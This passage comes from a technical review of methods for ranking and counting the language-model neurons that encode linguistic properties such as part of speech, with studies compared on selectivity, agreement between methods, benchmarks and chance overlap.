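| All | 96.04% | 92.09% | 95.01% | 92.16% |
| Top 20% | 90.16% | 84.32% | 89.01% | 75.13% |
| Random 20% | 28.45% | 64.28% | 75.83% | 71.11% |
| Bottom 20% | 16.86% | 59.02% | 66.82% | 59.13% |

Comparing the top neurons with a random set is a better test than comparing them with the bottom neurons. Durrani and colleagues chose the probe's penalties partly to widen the gap between top and bottom neurons, and they did not use the random neurons in that choice.

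The top neurons scored 62 points higher than random ones on part of speech, but only 4 points higher on CCG supertags. In a transformer version of ELMo, the top neurons scored 71.31% on CCG, random neurons 68.23% and the bottom neurons 67.11%, so the ranking made little difference. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information about complex syntax is spread redundantly across the network.

The L1 penalty may also contribute, since for BERT it was 100 times stronger for part of speech than for CCG. The part-of-speech probe therefore relies on fewer neurons, and a random 20% of neurons will miss most of them.

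### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising words. If the activations identify the word *the*, the probe can learn that *the* is a determiner without the model representing determiners as a category. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this:

1. Give each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawing common tags more often than rare ones.
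2. Use that tag for every occurrence of the word. For example, *cat* might always be a preposition and *run* always a plural noun.
3. Train the same kind of probe to predict these random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones.

The random tags form a *control task*, and the difference in step 4 is the probe's *selectivity*. Because the tags follow no linguistic pattern, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It can't learn the tags of words missing from the training data, so its accuracy can reach at most roughly the share of test words that also appear there.

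Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo's first layer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on part of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on part of speech and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

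Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which may explain its small lead in accuracy.

Durrani and colleagues used selectivity to check their rankings. For part of speech in BERT, they compared a probe on all 9,984 neurons with a new probe on the top 400. Accuracy fell only from 96.04% to 95.86%, while selectivity rose from 14.45 to 31.68, so accuracy on the random tags must have fallen from about 82% to 64%. Selectivity rose for all four models and all four kinds of tags. For semantic tags in BERT, it rose from 5.77 to 27.17.

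They count this as evidence that their selection works. But with 44 tags, the probe also shrank from 439,296 weights to 17,600, and a smaller probe usually memorises less, as Hewitt and Liang's experiment with the hidden layer shows. So a probe on 400 random neurons would probably also do worse on the random tags. A fairer test of the ranking would compare the top 400 neurons with random sets of 400 on both the real and the random tags.

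*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because control tasks are too unlike natural language. For example, *love* can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere. The best model for such a task memorises words and guesses the most frequent tag for unknown ones. Selectivity therefore measures only how easily a probe memorises words, although a probe could also learn the real task in other ways, such as from the surrounding words.

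Control accuracy may also depend on the activations, not just the probe. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses prompts to get tags from a model, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. This gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests showed the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that activations contain nothing about the random tags. If the activations make each word easy to identify, the random tags become easier for any probe to learn.

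### Separating the probe from the ranking

Good accuracy can come from a good ranking or from a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov point out that earlier studies usually tested a ranking with the same probe that had produced it, which makes it impossible to tell which of the two explains the accuracy.

To separate them, Antverg and Belinkov used three rankings, one from the weights of a linear probe, one from greedy selection with a Gaussian probe, and one from mean differences. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, for a total of seven. For every ranking, they trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the top-ranked neurons, increasing the number of neurons up to 150. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, property and layer in multilingual BERT, using nine languages, 13 properties and layers 2, 7 and 12.

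With the same probe, the original order usually beat the random order, and the random order usually beat the reversed one, as expected. All three methods therefore tend to rank informative neurons above uninformative ones.

Comparisons between probes were much less reliable. In almost half of the 156 combinations, every original ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed ranking, regardless of the probe. In the rest, one probe with a random or reversed ranking could beat the other probe with its best ranking, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy could choose a deliberately bad ranking over a good one.

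When a probe won with a bad ranking, it was often the Gaussian probe, partly because it memorises words. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every combination. Memorising helps especially with part of speech, because many function words, such as pronouns and determiners, nearly always have the same tag. In most of the part-of-speech combinations, the Gaussian probe beat the linear probe even with a random or reversed ranking.

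In other combinations, the linear probe outperformed the Gaussian probe even with a bad ranking, because few or none of the informative neurons had activations that followed a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian probe then modelled the labels badly, and its accuracy could fall as it received more neurons.

With 10 neurons, the Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear probe on six of the seven rankings, so at least some of its advantage does not come from the order of the neurons. Researchers should therefore compare rankings using the same probe, and preferably repeat the comparison with a different one. When Antverg and Belinkov compared rankings this way, the ranking by mean difference usually did somewhat worse than the other two methods.

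### How well random neurons do

Random neurons can predict a property well, which is a problem even when every ranking is tested with the same probe. Fan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on BERT's neurons for each of 20 part-of-speech tags, with no regularization penalties. Each classifier had to separate words with the tag from an equal number of other words, so guessing would score 0.50. Average accuracy was 0.81 with 30 random neurons from a layer of 768, and 0.92 with 100.

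Sets of 30 neurons chosen by four ranking methods scored between 0.91 and 0.95, and sets of 100 scored between 0.95 and 0.98. Choosing 100 neurons at random achieved 42 of the 48 percentage points between guessing and the best method. Small sets are better for comparing rankings because they leave the methods more room to improve on random selection.

Fan and colleagues think random neurons do well because the classifier can memorise the task. Redundancy is another possible reason, since 100 random neurons will include some that correlate with many neurons outside the set. We can't tell the two explanations apart from these accuracies, but running a control task on the same random sets would help.

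Fan and colleagues also argue that this test favours rankings from methods that resemble the classifier. Their results give only limited support for this. Ridge, a linear probe, scored highest, but with 30 neurons the mean-difference ranking, which uses no probe, scored within 0.01 of the lasso ranking.

### Agreement between methods

Because of these problems, Fan and colleagues proposed comparing the methods with each other. They assume a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it, and they borrow two scores from voting theory.

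*AvgOverlap* compares a method's top neurons with those of every other method, using intersection over union (IoU), and averages the results. It ignores the order of neurons within each list.

*NeuronVote* takes the order of neurons into account. Every method except the one being tested gives points to its top neurons, with more points for higher positions. The neurons with the most points form a pooled list, and the score is the intersection over union (IoU) of this list and the tested method's top neurons.

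For example, suppose we are testing method D with lists of three neurons, where first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neuron 5 | Neuron 8 | Neuron 2 |
| B | Neuron 8 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 9 |
| C | Neuron 8 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 7 |
| D | Neuron 8 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 4 |

D shares two neurons with A, two with B and one with C. The IoUs are 2/4, 2/4 and 1/5, so AvgOverlap is 0.4. For NeuronVote, A, B and C together give 8 points to neuron 8, 5 to neuron 5, 3 to neuron 2, and 1 each to neurons 7 and 9. The pooled list is therefore neurons 8, 5 and 2. D shares two of these, so its NeuronVote score is 2/4 = 0.5.

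Fan and colleagues calculated both scores for part-of-speech tags in BERT, averaging over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12. The table compares these scores with the classifier accuracies, which the team measured for only some of the methods.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
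| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 | – | – |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | – | – |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Every method agrees with the others far more than a random ranking does. Antverg and Belinkov similarly found that the top 100 neurons from their three rankings always shared more than the 1.69 neurons expected by chance. This is good evidence that the methods detect something real in the activations.

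The NeuronVote score is weaker evidence that the method with the highest score is the best. Fan and colleagues recommend the mean difference as the most consistent method because it had the highest NeuronVote score in eight of nine combinations of model and layer. But ridge has the highest accuracy in the table and the second-lowest NeuronVote score of the six methods. Either the accuracy test is misleading, perhaps because it favours ridge, or a method can find very predictive neurons that the others miss.

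Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could distort the result. Three of their six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties, and LCA closely resembles the lasso at the settings they used. The lasso's AvgOverlap of 0.240 is the average of its overlaps with the five other methods, which therefore add up to 1.20. If its overlap with LCA was near the reported maximum of 0.64, LCA contributed about half of that total. Adding another near-copy of the lasso would raise the scores of both the lasso and LCA without improving either ranking.

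They expect a large and varied set of methods to reduce this problem, and they publish the overlap between each pair of methods so that readers can spot groups of similar methods that raise one another's scores. They also argue that such groups don't fully explain the results, because the mean difference scores highest and uses no probe. Its overlap with LCA reached 66%.

Even very different methods can share a bias. Without normalization, both the mean difference and penalised probes favour neurons with large activations. If Fan and colleagues did not normalize, part of the agreement between methods could come from activation scale. MeanSelect corrects the mean difference for a neuron's range, which should improve the ranking, but its NeuronVote score in layer 6 of BERT was 0.476, compared with 0.550 for the mean difference. This lower agreement fits the explanation that scale contributes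 to the scores.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. If two neurons carry the same information, one method can choose the first and another the second, and both lists will be equally useful. The Gaussian method selects neurons greedily, which tends to skip near-copies, so its NeuronVote score of 0.169 is hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues call for further investigation of this method. They accept that a method that found an entirely different set of good neurons would score badly, but they think this is unlikely in practice.

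Tests on neurons with known concepts also conflict with the agreement scores. When Oikarinen and colleagues matched such neurons to concepts, IoU did better than the mean difference, whereas the mean difference scores well above IoU on NeuronVote. Agreement among methods therefore can't replace a test with known answers. The result doesn't show that IoU ranks BERT's neurons better, because the tasks differ and theirs included image models.

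### Benchmarks with known answers

Fan and colleagues consider it infeasible to label the correct neurons for many models and concepts, partly because several different sets may be correct. Other researchers avoid the problem by setting up the model so that they already know which neurons are correct.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, added new information to a small, known set of a language model's weights and checked whether five methods could find those weights. They also switched off the neurons that each method selected for a memorised text and measured how much of the text the model forgot. The two tests ranked the methods consistently, which suggests that switching off neurons is a reasonable test when the right neurons aren't known in advance. But even the successful methods selected neurons that weren't specific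 to one text. A memorised passage is also very different from a category such as past tense, so the result may not hold for linguistic properties.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to carry out a chosen algorithm with chosen components, while preventing the other components from affecting the output. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included a similar model in a larger benchmark. Their model reads a sentence in which John gives something away and has to name the other person mentioned, Mary. They know which connections between components do this, so they can measure how well a method separates those connections from the rest. The components are mostly attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the benchmark doesn't test rankings of single neurons.

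The newest benchmarks use synthetic data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from known features, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies. They use these activations to test sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a larger set of rarely active features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 known features to test the evaluation methods. It measures how closely each autoencoder's learned features match the known ones, then checks whether common scores, including sparse probing, are higher for the autoencoders that match more closely.

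The same approach could test whether masking, retraining or NeuronVote gives higher scores to better rankings of neurons. But each feature in the synthetic model is a random direction that involves nearly all the dimensions, so a ranking has no small set of correct neurons to find.

None of these benchmarks puts a linguistic property into known neurons of a language model. A researcher could easily build a simple one that does by taking real activations from BERT, inventing a label for half of the words, changing the activations of 20 chosen neurons on those words, and counting how many of the 20 each method ranks in its top 20. A fair benchmark would need to include several kinds of change, because raising the neurons' average activations would favor the mean difference, while changing only their spread would favor the Gaussian probe.

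## How many neurons a linguistic property needs

Published counts range from about ten neurons for one property to more than 2,000. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers count. Some look for a single attribute, such as tense, in one layer, while others look for a whole tag set across all layers. They also differ in how much accuracy they will give up. Each count is only an upper limit, since a better selection method might find a smaller set.

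### Whole tag sets

Durrani and colleagues used LCA to find minimal sets of layer-output dimensions for entire tag sets in four models. In each cell below, the first number is for accuracy within 0.5 percentage points of the full probe's, and the second is for accuracy within 2 points.

| Model | All neurons | Part of speech | Semantic tags | Chunks | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9,984 | 400 / 250 | 400 / 250 | 1,000 / 600 | 1,500 / 698 |
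| XLNet | 9,984 | 400 / 250 | 400 / 400 | 1,000 / 600 | 1,500 / 734 |
| Transformer-ELMo | 7,168 | 430 / 215 | 716 / 286 | 860 / 430 | 2,365 / 716 |
| ELMo | 3,072 | 368 / 153 | 307 / 307 | 983 / 614 | 1,014 / 675 |

At 0.5 points, part of speech takes about 400 neurons in every model, even though BERT has more than three times as many neurons as ELMo. This similarity is harder to see in percentages, since 400 neurons are 4% of BERT and 368 are 12% of ELMo.

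Chunks and supertags take more neurons than part of speech. BERT needs 1,000 neurons for chunks and 400 for part of speech, even though there are only 22 chunk tags and 44 part-of-speech tags. Durrani and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of syntax. A chunk tag depends more on the neighbouring words than a part-of-speech tag does. For example, *capital* is inside a noun phrase in *the capital* and at the start of one in *capital is scarce*, but it is a singular noun in both.

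The penalties could also explain the rising counts, because in BERT the L1 penalty weakens from part of speech to chunks to supertags as the counts rise. In Transformer-ELMo, however, the search chose the same penalties for the first three tag sets, and the counts still rise, from 430 for part of speech to 716 for semantic tags and 860 for chunks. Something other than the penalties must therefore account for at least part of the pattern.

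Loosening the tolerance reduces the neuron count most for supertags. In Transformer-ELMo the count falls from 2,365 to 716, and the extra 1,649 neurons raise test accuracy by only 1.6 points. Across the four models, the count ranges from 1,014 to 2,365 at the tighter tolerance and from 675 to 734 at the looser one. At the looser tolerance, supertags in BERT need only about 100 more neurons than chunks, which is one step in the search.

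The counts are also noisy. BERT's 698 neurons for supertags were chosen for the 2-point tolerance, but they scored 91.73% on the test data, only 0.43 points below the full probe. That already meets the 0.5-point tolerance, for which the table gives 1,500 neurons. The 250 neurons for part of speech lost 2.34 points, more than the tolerance allows. Durrani and colleagues presumably chose the set sizes on development data, where the accuracies were slightly different. A count could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the difference between 1,000 and 1,500 neurons is weak evidence that supertags need more neurons than chunks do.

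A stopping rule based on accuracy over all words can also miss errors on rare tags. A set of neurons can stay within 0.5 points of the full probe while mislabelling every word of a tag that covers less than 0.5% of the text. The 400 neurons for part of speech may therefore be enough for the common tags but not for all 44.

### Single attributes

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for one attribute at a time, such as tense, case or gender, in the final layer of multilingual BERT. Across 36 languages, they needed about 35 of the layer's 768 dimensions per attribute. In fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, they needed about 10. These numbers are roughly where the average normalized mutual information (NMI) curve flattens, so they are less exact than counts based on a fixed tolerance.

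Some attributes need far fewer dimensions. Two BERT dimensions are enough to separate most English present-tense verbs from past-tense ones. On average, though, the best two dimensions reach an NMI of 0.306 in fastText and only about half that in BERT. With 50 dimensions, the gap shrinks to 0.053. In the Indic languages, however, BERT is ahead with only two dimensions.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information more than BERT does. Some of the difference may come from how the two models are built. FastText's vectors have 300 dimensions and BERT's have 768, so 10 fastText dimensions are 3% of the vector, while 35 BERT dimensions are 5%. Each fastText model also covers one language, whereas multilingual BERT uses the same dimensions for about a hundred. FastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of letters, which gives it direct access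 to endings such as *-ed*.

With 50 dimensions, fastText still encodes most attributes better than BERT, but not animacy, gender or number. In many languages, words agree with their neighbours in gender and number, so a model that uses context may have an advantage for those two attributes.

The reported curve cannot fall, so a flat stretch can mean either that the remaining dimensions contain nothing new or that the Gaussian probe can no longer use the dimensions it receives. The figure of 35 therefore depends on this probe, and another probe might keep improving with more dimensions.

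The results of 35 neurons for tense and 400 for Penn tags in BERT don't conflict, because the tasks and search methods differ. Tense in English is a choice between two labels, whereas the Penn tags require a probe to distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and other classes and also to identify number, tense and degree. Spread over 44 tags, 400 neurons come to about nine per tag. Durrani and colleagues also searched all 13 sets of vectors, and their search moved in steps of about 100 neurons, so it could not have returned 35. The two counts are similar as percentages (4.6% and 4%), but this means little because the studies divide by different totals.

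### Labels that need few neurons

The number of neurons needed also varies between labels in the same tag set. Durrani and colleagues compared how many neurons their ranking selected for each label. Interjections and the word *to* needed few in every model, while plural proper nouns needed many. The semantic tag for equating, as in *as tall as you*, needed fewer than the one for organisations. The chunk tag for the inside of a particle phrase needed few, while the one for the beginning of a verb phrase needed many.

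Durrani and colleagues explain this by word class. Closed classes, which rarely gain new members, and unambiguous words don't need context, so a few neurons are enough. Nouns, verbs and adjectives are open classes and often have several meanings. Interjections fit this account poorly, since linguists usually count them as an open class. Three simpler differences between the labels might produce a similar pattern.

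One factor is how many different words a property covers. The Penn tag TO covers a single word, so a neuron that detects *to* can predict the tag perfectly without representing any grammatical category. Plural proper nouns include thousands of names, and no single name accounts for many of the occurrences.

Ambiguity also increases the number of neurons a property needs. The word *drops* can be a noun or a verb, so the probe needs neurons that reflect the context as well as the word. Plural proper nouns are easy to confuse with ordinary plurals, particularly in company names that contain words such as *systems*.

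Frequency may also matter, but it can't explain all the differences. *To* is very common in newspaper text and plural proper nouns are rare, yet plural proper nouns need more neurons. Frequency is a more plausible cause for interjections, which are rarer still. Fitting a label with 100 examples can reduce the probe's loss far less than fitting one with 20,000, so the L1 penalty may leave the rarer label only a few nonzero weights. That label will then seem to need few neurons even if many carry information about it.

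A control task for each label would help separate these explanations. A researcher could pick random words that match a tag's words in number and frequency, treat them as a label, and count the neurons that label needs. If a random label that covers one common word needs as few neurons as TO, then the count for TO reflects the vocabulary and not the grammar. Durrani and colleagues used control tasks to check the accuracy of whole sets of neurons, which doesn't answer this question.

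The count also depends on where annotators draw the boundaries between categories. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons in Pythia that respond to the names of players of different sports, so a probe for "athlete" needs several of them. They also point out that a model could represent a living female soccer player with three neurons, one for each part of the description. A probe would then do badly with one neuron and well with three, although each neuron has a clear role. The beginning of a verb phrase can be a main verb, an auxiliary, *to* or an adverb, so its high count may also reflect several small categories under one tag.

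### Where the neurons are

In XLNet and both versions of ELMo, most of the top neurons for part of speech and semantic tags are in the lower layers, while the final layers contribute most to supertags. BERT, by contrast, has top neurons in every layer for every task, but layers 4 to 7 contribute most to semantic tags, the middle and upper layers to chunks, and the final layers to supertags.

The neurons for a single label can be in different layers from those for its tag set as a whole. In all four models, Durrani and colleagues found the neurons for foreign words mainly in the last layers, and those for adjectives and locations in the initial vectors or the first layer. The neurons for personal pronouns had no consistent location.

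Durrani and colleagues argue that one probe trained on all layers locates information more precisely than a separate probe for each layer. Earlier work trained separate part-of-speech probes on Transformer-ELMo and found almost the same accuracy in layers 1, 2 and 3, whereas the joint probe takes most of its top neurons from layer 1. But the joint probe's result could be misleading, because a penalised probe can favour one layer for a slight advantage even if all three carry nearly the same information. The separate probes show that layers 2 and 3 also contain the information needed to predict part of speech. Normalizing the activations can change each layer's share of the top neurons as well, as the experiments on BERT's last layer showed.

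In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) studied larger units of syntax. Their probe receives the vectors of two words and predicts the type of the smallest phrase that contains both. It did best on RoBERTa's middle layers. The top neurons for clauses and for noun phrases were also mostly in the middle, but the upper layers contributed less to clauses than to noun phrases.

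For clauses, the probe also used neurons in the initial vectors, which contain information about each word's position. This may be a shortcut, because two words that are far apart usually belong together only at the level of the clause, so the probe can often predict "clause" from distance alone. These neurons can therefore rank highly even if they have nothing to do with syntax.

### Model size

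BERT and ELMo are small by later standards, and the counts for them are of layer-output dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues counted MLP neurons in Pythia models of seven sizes. Their tasks covered 16 parts of speech, 29 dependency relations (such as subject and object) and 22 morphological features, all in English. For morphology, they made the test stricter by taking negative examples from the same word class, so a past-tense probe had to separate past-tense verbs from other verbs.

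They trained probes with between 1 and 256 neurons and kept the F1 score of the best layer. The best single neuron did almost as well as a set of eight when averaged over all models and properties, though many of the properties were not linguistic.

Gurnee and colleagues expected larger models to need fewer neurons per property, and on average they did, especially for programming languages and facts about people. But the results for part of speech hardly changed from the smallest model to the largest, and for some very simple properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. The largest model has 16,384 MLP neurons per layer and the smallest has 2,048, so the same number of neurons is a much smaller share of a layer in the largest model.

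They suggest two processes that could produce these results. In the first, larger models learn rarer properties that a small model may not represent at all, and some of these get their own neuron. Part of speech is so useful for prediction that even the smallest model has learned it, which leaves little room for change as models grow. In the second, one neuron in a small model corresponds to several more specific neurons in a large one. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model. An average over many properties can hide both processes, because the first lowers the number of neurons a property needs and the second raises it.

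Prefixes and suffixes were a clear exception to the rule that few neurons are enough. Probes with many neurons predicted them fairly well, but sparse probes did not. Gurnee and colleagues think dedicated MLP neurons are unnecessary here because the token's initial vector already identifies the prefix or suffix. A property can therefore be easy to find in one kind of neuron but spread across many neurons of another kind.

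The number of neurons a property appears to need also depends on the metric. Gurnee and colleagues examined two-word compounds such as *social security* in the early layers of the one-billion-parameter model. For each compound, one to five neurons usually had clearly higher F1 scores than the rest, which suggests that very few are needed. But the probe's loss kept falling as they added more neurons, before levelling off.

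F1 measures only whether the probe puts a word on the correct side of a threshold, while loss also falls when the probe becomes more certain. A model that has to distinguish *social security* from thousands of other phrases may benefit from that extra certainty, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons at which the loss stops falling may be closer to the number the model uses.

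### Newer decoder models

Recent studies examine decoder models, which generate text, but they count neurons in ways that make comparison with the earlier figures difficult. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) gave Llama-3-8B the beginnings of sentences and looked for neurons that predict whether the *next* word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They read neuron values from the linear branch of the feed-forward block, which the block multiplies by a gate, so their neurons differ slightly from the MLP neurons in Pythia.

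For each sentence they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the model's prediction, using a method called integrated gradients. It gradually raises a neuron from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect on the output. They selected neurons in three steps:

1. For each sentence and layer, keep the 5% of neurons with the highest contributions, about 700 of 14,336.
2. For each part of speech, keep the 100 neurons that appear most often in these lists.
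3. Discard neurons that appear about equally often for all four parts of speech, using a chi-squared test.

In the last layer, 97 neurons remained. Given only which of these 97 were among the top contributors for a sentence, a linear classifier identified the next word's part of speech 91% of the time, compared with about 42% for always guessing "noun". Over all 32 layers, the procedure selected 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

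The number 97 depends heavily on the settings. The second step allows at most 400 neurons per layer, however many are relevant, and the procedure does not search for the smallest set that works. Before the chi-squared test, there were 202 selected neurons in the last layer, and the classifier's accuracy was about the same, 90%. The test sentences were also easy, because Saki Norouzi and colleagues kept only those for which GPT-4o-mini gave ten continuations whose next words all had the same part of speech as the real one.

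The accuracy is also hard to compare with that of an ordinary probe because the contributions are calculated from the model's output, so the classifier's inputs already depend on the word the model is about to predict. An ordinary probe receives only activations, and 97 activations might well give lower accuracy.

Accuracy averaged 73% in the first five layers and 92% in the last five. In XLNet and Transformer-ELMo, the top neurons for part of speech were in the lower layers. The two results are compatible because the part-of-speech results concern the current word, which the model receives as input, while the accuracy figures concern the next word, which it has to predict.

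An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, counted neurons for sentences and phrases in GPT-2, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. They adapted a rhythm-based technique from brain research. Every sentence in their text has four words (or four syllables in Chinese), split into two equal phrases. If we treat four words as arriving each second, a new phrase starts twice a second and a new sentence once a second. An MLP neuron whose activation rises and falls once a second may be tracking sentences, and one that does so twice a second may be tracking phrases.

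An and colleagues applied two tests. They first shuffled each neuron's activations 1,000 times and kept the neurons whose rhythm fell outside the range that covered 95% of the shuffles. They then compared the strength of each remaining neuron's rhythm with its strength on text with the words of each sentence in random order, and counted the neuron if the difference was at least two standard deviations above the average difference. In the Chinese experiment, the highest share of such neurons in any layer was:

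| Model | Highest share in one layer |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.5% |
| Gemma | 27% |
| Gemma 2 | 22% |

These neurons were most common in the early layers of Gemma, the middle layers of GPT-2 and the later layers of Llama and GLM-4. The older pattern of syntax in the upper layers therefore does not hold for every architecture. An and colleagues suggest that the newer versions of Llama and Gemma use fewer neurons for syntax and the rest for more advanced tasks.

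The cutoff of two standard deviations makes this conclusion doubtful. The cutoff depends on the average and spread of the neurons' own scores, so some neurons will pass it in almost any model. If the scores were normally distributed, about 2.3% would pass for each rhythm, regardless of how much syntax the model represents. A lower peak can mean that the neurons are spread more evenly over the layers, or that fewer have extreme scores.

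The rhythm may also come from parts of speech. Suppose every sentence follows the pattern of *old dogs chase cats*. A neuron that fires on verbs fires once per sentence, and a neuron that fires on nouns fires twice. Shuffling the words breaks both rhythms, so both neurons would differ from the control and could be mistaken for sentence or phrase neurons.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (May 2026) is closer in design to the earlier studies. It trains probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, selects neurons with the lasso, and trains new probes on the selected neurons. The new probes still work well with 0.01% of the neurons, or about ten. Grammaticality is a single yes-or-no property, so the right comparison is with the 35 dimensions per attribute in multilingual BERT, not the 400 for part of speech.

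None of these decoder studies repeats the BERT procedure with a full tag set and a fixed tolerance, so they can't show whether the number of neurons needed for part of speech has changed since 2020. They suggest that small sets of neurons remain informative in models with billions of parameters, although Llama-3-8B is small compared with the leading models of 2026.

### Sufficient and exclusive sets

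A set of neurons $C$ is *sufficient* for a property if a probe on $C$ is nearly as accurate as a probe on all neurons:

$$A(C) \geq A(\text{all}) - \delta.$$

It is *exclusive* if the other neurons are of little use without it:

$$A(\text{all} \setminus C) \approx A_{\text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline could be the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag. Every count so far concerns the first condition, and a set can meet it without coming close to the second. Suppose 50 neurons all switch on for plural nouns and off for singular ones. One of them is sufficient, so the minimal set has one neuron, but 50 neurons carry the property. A probe on the other 49 would lose nothing.

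Real models are often closer to this example than the small counts suggest. When Arps and colleagues trained probes to mark where phrases begin and end in RoBERTa, probes using 20–30% of the neurons were as accurate as probes using all of them. It hardly mattered whether the neurons came from the top of the ranking, from the bottom or at random. RoBERTa has 9,984 neurons, so almost any 2,000 to 3,000 would be enough. For a different version of chunking, BERT needed 1,000 selected neurons. The models and tags differ, but the comparison suggests that careful selection reduces the number of neurons needed by a factor of two or three. It doesn't show that the remaining neurons lack the information.

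Part of speech in BERT is similar, since even a probe on the lowest-ranked 5% of neurons reached 93.20%. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same pattern in single neurons, where a few stood out for each compound but all of the top 50 had high F1 scores.

Redundancy also makes it risky to interpret *which* neurons a ranking selects. Arps and colleagues replaced up to two thirds of the words in their data with others from similar grammatical contexts, which produced nonsense with normal syntax. The top neurons for this text overlapped little with those for ordinary text. They conclude that the probe relied on neurons for syntax in the nonsense text and partly on neurons for meaning in the ordinary text. But if many sets of neurons are about equally good, even a small change in the data could change the ranking. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could check how much the rankings overlap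 between two samples of ordinary text.

Comparing very small sets of selected and random neurons gives better evidence for concentration. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* makes this comparison with 30 random sets of each size. Random neurons do fairly well, so information about grammaticality is widespread. Selected neurons do better, and their lead grows as the sets get smaller, which would not happen if all neurons carried equal amounts of information. On average for Pythia, the best single neuron scores 0.26 higher in F1 than a random one, while the best eight score only about 0.15 higher than a random eight.

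Testing whether only the selected neurons carry a property requires removing them and searching again among the rest. BERT has enough neurons for 24 separate sets of 400. If only the first set could predict part of speech within half a point of the full probe, it would be reasonable to say that those 400 neurons hold the property. If ten sets could, a probe would still need only 400 neurons, but at least 4,000 would carry the information.

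## Whether properties and languages share neurons

To measure how many neurons two properties or two languages share, researchers rank the neurons separately for each, take the top of each ranking, and count the neurons that appear in both. Knowing how many neurons each property needs isn't enough, because tense and grammatical number could each need 50 neurons and share all of them or none.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

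Even two random sets will usually overlap a little. Suppose we draw 100 of a layer's 768 neurons at random, then draw another 100 the same way. Each neuron in the first set has a probability of 100/768 of being in the second, so the expected overlap is 100 × 100/768, or about 13 neurons. In general, two random sets of $k$ neurons from $d$ share

$$\frac{k^2}{d}$$

neurons on average. The actual number varies. In this example its standard deviation is about 3, so an overlap of 30 would be almost impossible by chance. The table shows the expected overlap for several set sizes that researchers have used.

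| Neurons to choose from | Size of each set | Expected overlap | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100 | 13.0 | 13% |
| 768 | 50 | 3.3 | 6.5% |
| 1,024 | 50 | 2.4 | 4.9% |
| 768 | 30 | 1.2 | 3.9% |
| 9,984 | 30 | 0.09 | 0.3% |

An overlap of 13% is about what chance would produce between sets of 100 neurons from one layer, but far above chance for sets of 30 neurons from all of BERT.

The formula assumes that an uninformative ranking is equally likely to pick any neuron. Suppose 20 neurons vary so much that they appear in the top 50 of every ranking, whatever the property. Two otherwise random sets would then share these 20 plus 30 × 30/748 others, or about 21 instead of 3.3. In that case, a better baseline is the overlap between unrelated rankings, such as those for Spanish number and French tense.

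### Labels within one language

Linguistic Correlation Analysis gives each label its own list of top neurons, so researchers can compare the lists. Dalvi and colleagues found neurons common to all the adjective tags, along with others specific to comparatives (*taller*) or superlatives (*tallest*). They also found that a single neuron for the French part-of-speech tag "future verb" corresponded to several neurons for finer morphological tags, which separate third-person singular futures from plural ones. They conclude that the model recognises a hierarchy of properties.

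The evidence for shared neurons consists of examples, without overlap counts. If two labels each had 40 top neurons out of about 2,000, they would share about 0.8 neurons on average by chance, so even a handful of shared neurons would be notable.

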